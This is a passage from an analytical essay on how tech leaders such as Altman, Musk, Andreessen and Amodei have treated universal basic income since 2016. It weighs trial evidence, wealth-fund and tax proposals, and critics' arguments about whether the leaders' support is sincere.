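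The largest trials do not show a rise in employment. Mayors for a Guaranteed Income announced in May 2025 that twenty studies did show one, and it argues that cash helps people pay for the childcare and transport they need to get to work. That may be true in some places, but OpenResearch's recipients missed work for lack of childcare or transport about as often as the control group did.

Hughes was more cautious, saying he hoped people would see that a guaranteed income "will not work alone". He pointed out that $500 or $1,000 a month cannot keep up with the costs of housing, health care and education, and suggested starting with automatic payments during recessions. He is now close to Sadowski's view that cash should come alongside other help. Altman declined to discuss the results with Ludden and later became less enthusiastic about cash payments.

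The disagreement is partly about values. The OpenResearch trial was disappointing if the aim of a basic income is to raise earnings or create entrepreneurs, but it succeeded if the aim is to let people on low incomes spend more and work slightly less. Whether that is worth $12,000 a year per person depends on what else the money could buy.

### What a pilot cannot test

OpenResearch paid 1,000 people scattered across 19 counties, too few in any one place to show how a universal payment would affect wages and prices. A Dallas restaurant owner who employed one of them would have had no reason to change the other workers' wages. If every cook and driver in the city had received the money, wages might have risen or fallen, local shops would have had more customers, and landlords might have raised rents. Studies of GiveDirectly's village-wide payments in Kenya can measure some of these effects,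 but the villages have few large employers and Uber does not operate there.

Nobody in Illinois or Texas paid higher taxes or lost a public programme to fund the trial. Under a real UBI, the taxes that paid for it might also discourage work. Sadowski feared that the way a UBI was funded would leave the poor with less. A donor-funded pilot cannot test this, and it would be unethical to take Medicaid away from participants to find out.

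The payments were also temporary. People who know the money will stop after three years have good reason to keep their jobs, so a permanent income might reduce work more. It might also give people the confidence to retrain or start a business that takes ten years to pay off. Corinth and Mayhew add that the pandemic and its aftermath affected every trial they reviewed, and that social norms about work could shift if everyone had a permanent income.

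They also doubt that the results would apply to an economy that AI had already transformed, the situation Altman had in mind when he proposed the study. OpenResearch's recipients could usually find another job if they left one. If AI had taken most of those jobs, employers would have less need to compete for workers, and $1,000 a month might be most of what a person had to live on.

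## What have tech leaders said and done about basic income since 2016?

The tech leaders who promoted basic income around 2016 no longer agree about it. Altman has moved from cash towards shared ownership, Musk promises a "high" income instead of a basic one, and Andreessen has rejected the idea. Amodei would consider a UBI if AI permanently removes a large share of jobs. Altman and Amodei have both suggested taxes that their own companies would pay, though neither company has had to pay one yet. These proposals go further than Sadowski's article would lead readers to expect.

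### Altman's move from cash to shares

Y Combinator's 2016 announcement left open who would pay for a basic income. Altman gave an answer in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, which he discussed the next year at an event recorded in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*. For a future in which AI pushes the price of many kinds of labour towards zero, he proposed an American Equity Fund, which would tax land and the market value of companies and share the proceeds among citizens. Because the tax would be on companies' market value rather than their profit, a highly valued AI company would owe money even in a year when it made a loss.

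The fund would pay each person about $13,500 a year after ten years, according to *Beyond Redistribution* by Liu, a researcher at Harvard Law School. That is slightly more than recipients got in Altman's trial, but Liu thinks it is far too little to free people from the need to work.

On 30 April 2026, Altman told the head of The Atlantic that he no longer believed in UBI as strongly as he once had, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He still thought a fixed payment could be useful, but he wanted people to share in the gains as AI shifted the balance between labour and capital. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, lists two ways Altman would do this. One is "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of the computing power that runs AI, and the other is a public wealth fund,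 a publicly owned pool of shares or other assets whose returns go to citizens.

OpenAI had proposed such a fund earlier that month, in a 13-page policy paper. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*, reports that AI companies would supply part of the money. OpenAI also suggested relying less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on corporate income, capital gains and automated labour, because it expected AI to shrink the wage bill that now funds Social Security and other programmes. But it named no corporate tax rate and left policymakers and AI companies to work out how to finance the fund, as The Decoder noted.

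In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a plan to start the fund with donated shares. Nobody had settled the size of the stake, but some people in the industry guessed it would be between 1 and 5 per cent. A rival bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would require a 50 per cent contribution. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026).

A small donated stake would not come close to paying for a basic income. Five per cent of a company worth $1 trillion is $50 billion, or roughly $150 for each American. If that money earned 5 per cent a year, the annual dividend would be about $7 per person. Sanders's 50 per cent would yield only about $75 a year from a company of that size. Either fund would need stakes in many very valuable companies to pay a basic income.

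Altman's shift to a public wealth fund partly meets his critics' demands. Rushkoff had asked for assets instead of cash, and Morozov had wanted users to own their data. But owning a small share of the fund gives a citizen no say in what OpenAI automates, and a voluntary donation is a much weaker commitment than the compulsory tax Altman proposed in 2021.

### Musk, Andreessen and Amodei

Musk's language has become grander. Bélisle-Pipon quotes him as saying in 2024 that in a "benign scenario" probably nobody would have a job and there would be "universal high income". More recently, according to Knight, he predicted that work would become optional within 10 to 20 years and that people would not need to save. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that by November 2026 he was arguing for the government to fund this high income. He did not name an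 amount or a tax in any of these remarks.

Musk's record in government fits poorly with his promise. When the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, cut staff at federal agencies, Musk's answer to who would do their work was AI, particularly chatbots, according to Liu. The cuts reached Social Security's field offices and the tax service, though a universal payment would need one agency to deliver it and another to collect the money.

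Andreessen turned against UBI. Fouksman and Klein count him among those who publicly endorsed it, though his early remarks showed interest more than commitment. In October 2023, he wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen 2023) that a UBI would "turn people into zoo animals to be farmed by the state". He argued that people are meant to be useful and proud of their work, and that technology will not leave them without work, because human wants have no limit and higher productivity raises wages. If he is right about the second point, the automation case for UBI fails, because it assumes that technology will leave people without work.

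Amodei came to the subject later. In May 2025 he warned of mass job losses in white-collar work and suggested a "token tax" on AI companies, Anthropic included, to offset them. The blog post *UBI* (2025) recounts the interview. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process and that companies charge for.)

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei put basic income last in a sequence of responses. He would begin with better data on job losses, then insure workers who have to take a lower-paid job and pay employers to keep staff. He would turn to long-term income support only if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour on a large scale. A UBI could then draw on "taxes on relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax", though he gave no rates.

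The accompanying framework, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, ties each response to a level of unemployment. At about 5 per cent, the company recommends expanding savings accounts that hold investments and letting them include stakes in AI companies. At 10 per cent, it would prioritise more generous unemployment insurance. It includes basic income only for "unprecedented" unemployment, as one option alongside public wealth funds and other ways of sharing equity. Anthropic also committed $200 million to economic policy research and $150 million to a fellowship programme, and said it was willing to help fund the responses it recommends.

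### The critics' case since 2016

Fouksman and Klein judge UBI's supporters in Silicon Valley by how they treat workers and pay tax. In 2016, direct employees of the Valley's tech firms earned an average of $113,000 a year, while subcontracted cleaners, cooks and drivers averaged $19,900. Nearly a third of these subcontracted workers had no health insurance, and more than a third had incomes below twice the federal poverty line. Facebook, whose chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had endorsed UBI, hired the people who removed violent and sexual posts through outside contractors, often in low-wage countries. Musk fought a union at Tesla and answered complaints about injuries, pay and hours partly by offering more parties and frozen yogurt.

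Fouksman and Klein ask why people who would share their wealth through a basic income won't share it through wages. They suspect the supporters see UBI as a gift from the successful rather than a share the public is owed for the research, infrastructure and data behind the supporters' fortunes. They accept that Musk and Zuckerberg may really worry about poverty, but call it an "irreconcilable contradiction" to support redistribution while avoiding tax.

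That goes too far, because somebody can want a higher tax on every company without volunteering to pay more than competitors do. Musk's resistance to a union is harder to excuse, because he was opposing workers' bargaining power, which is one of the main things a generous UBI would increase. His record suggests that he supports cash for the poor but not power for workers.

Liu argues that when tech leaders present UBI as the answer to automation, they make automation seem beyond anyone's control, when in fact managers choose it. Amazon decides which warehouse tasks to automate partly to control workers and cut costs, and shops introduced self-checkout to shift work onto customers. If the public believes job losses are inevitable, it will debate compensation and leave decisions about automation to executives. Liu would give workers an earlier say in those decisions through unions, employee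 ownership and industry-wide bargaining.

She also thinks a UBI could speed up job losses, since companies might automate faster if they knew the state would support the people they laid off. That depends on who pays for the UBI. If it is funded by general taxation, a company that replaces its staff passes the cost of supporting them to everyone else. A tax on automated labour, which OpenAI has floated, would make the company bear more of that cost and could slow automation.

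Bélisle-Pipon builds on Sadowski's claim that promoting UBI deflects criticism. He adds the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of "symbolic violence", domination that people accept because they don't recognise it. He argues that UBI makes the owners of AI look like benefactors and everyone else look like passive recipients, and that people who accept the payment as fair also come to accept the gap between themselves and the owners. The companies then gain what he calls a social licence, or public consent to put AI everywhere.

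This account of what the talk of UBI might do is plausible but hard to test, because it treats public support for UBI as a sign of domination and public rejection as the elite's failure to win people over. Bélisle-Pipon's more specific complaints are easier to check. He objected that tech leaders offered cash without free access to AI, though Altman's "basic compute" would partly provide it. He also wrote that their UBI excludes people outside the United States, although people all over the world supplied the data. That is broadly true of the national proposals, but Google's philanthropic arm and a foundation started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz have funded GiveDirectly's cash programmes in East Africa.

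In *Whatever happened to U.B.I.?*, Read tries to explain why tech leaders lost enthusiasm for basic income. He thinks many of them saw it as a pittance to keep a jobless underclass quiet. Then Altman's trial found that people with a basic income worked a little less, which Read takes as a sign that they could hold out against poor wages. "No wonder Altman and Musk don't talk about it anymore," he writes. But recipients did not get higher pay, so the trial is weak evidence that basic income gave them more power over employers. Altman could just as easily have lost faith because the gains in well-being faded.

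### Testing the claim about motive

If tech leaders back UBI mainly to protect themselves, they should favour versions that cost their companies little and lose interest when asked to pay. If they are sincerely worried about people losing work, they should back taxes on themselves, even when those taxes have a chance of passing. Paying for pilots fits both explanations, because pilots help show whether the policy works but also cost a billionaire little and are good for his reputation.

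Altman's 2021 plan is some of the best evidence that tech leaders' support for basic income is sincere, because an investor who only wanted to calm the public had no need to propose a tax on the value of companies. Amodei's token tax is also evidence of sincerity, although a tax on the whole industry would hurt Anthropic less than giving away the same money alone, because its rivals would also pay.

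The later proposals are easier to reconcile with self-interest. OpenAI's paper still suggests higher taxes, but it doesn't specify a corporate rate for companies to accept or refuse. Lichtenberg reports that Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". A wealth fund that starts with donated shares would also let the donors decide how much they give.

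Spending on legislation would be a better guide to tech leaders' priorities than their essays. The researchers on Altman's trial helped change the law in Illinois, but only so that participants could keep their other benefits. The large political spending was on a different issue, California's Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of the state's billionaires, with about 90 per cent of the revenue going to health care. Wealthy opponents, many of them from Silicon Valley, gave $378.4 million to defeat it and to support competing measures, against $33.5 million on the other side, according to *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one to kill* (Hong, 2026). The Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave about $102 million. Voters rejected the tax in November 2026 by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent.

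The vote shows how hard some of the richest people in tech will fight a tax on their wealth, but it is not evidence that supporters of UBI are insincere, since the tax was not meant to fund a basic income and Brin was not one of UBI's prominent champions. There were also reasons other than greed to oppose the tax. Governor Gavin Newsom argued that billionaires would leave the state, and said he would support a national tax instead. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, who did endorse UBI, said he would stay in California for eight years and arranged with Meta to be able to pay the tax without losing his ownership stake. This suggests he was willing to comply with the tax, but not that he campaigned for it.

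Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, is harder to classify. He wants to tax capital gains at the same rate as wages and use the money to exempt everyone who earns under $100,000 from federal income tax. This is not a UBI and would do nothing for people with no income, but it would probably cost investors like him a great deal. He also compared California's tax to the behaviour of "a junkie". His position is consistent if he objects specifically to one-off state taxes, but it is also convenient for him, because he expects the federal reform only at some point before 2040.

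Some supporters still favour cash payments. The AI Pledge for Humanity commits its signatories to invest "meaningfully" from their AI-related earnings in bringing about a basic income, and to build the political will for it. Moskovitz has signed it, and so has Albert Wenger, an investor who was already blogging about basic income in 2013. The pledge sets no minimum contribution, so a signatory could honour it by giving very little. But Wenger has supported the policy for more than a decade, which is hard to explain as a wish for good publicity.

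These tech leaders do not all have the same motive. Musk makes lavish promises but is hostile to unions, which self-interest explains better than sincere concern does. Sincere concern better explains Wenger's record. Altman's record fits either explanation, depending on whether one gives more weight to the tax he proposed or to his later preference for a fund with no settled source of money.

These plans have not been tested, because the mass unemployment that is supposed to trigger them has not arrived. Anthropic would watch unemployment first, and then signs such as labour's share of national income. HRD America reported US unemployment of 4.0 per cent in November 2026, which is below even the mildest of Anthropic's scenarios. The evidence does point to losses for some workers. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs estimated in the spring that AI was cutting about 16,000 American jobs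 a month, with young workers losing a disproportionate share. The bank has also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, though executives may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. Pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and the International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI may be one cause, but the figure alone cannot separate it from others.

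### Does the motive matter?

Defenders of UBI can reply that none of this settles whether the policy is good, because a payment that covers a family's rent does so whatever the motives of the billionaire who campaigned for it. Several of the critics accept this. Liu grants that a UBI could reduce inequality and help people who lose their jobs. The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* supports the policy and objects only that its new admirers love it "for all the wrong reasons".

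Self-interest might even make tech leaders more dependable allies. Rushkoff had criticised tech companies for needing customers with money, but the former US labour secretary Robert Reich, whom Knight quotes, sees that need as a possible source of political will for redistribution. A company that needs customers has a reason to want payments large enough to spend, and that reason would last longer than a charitable mood. But each company would gain from the spending even if its competitors paid all the tax, which weakens Reich's argument.

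Motives matter more in choosing between versions of the policy. Someone who wants to protect a company's profits will tend to prefer a small payment, a voluntary fund or a tax on somebody else, and these choices decide who gains. Motives also help predict whether a supporter will still back the policy when Congress debates a tax rate. Mureithi, writing for Basic Income News, also calls for scrutiny of tech leaders' motives, and warns that powerful companies could use a guaranteed payment to win public acceptance of disruption while a few owners keep the gains from automation. Mureithi still argues for a basic income on grounds of economic security and individual freedom.
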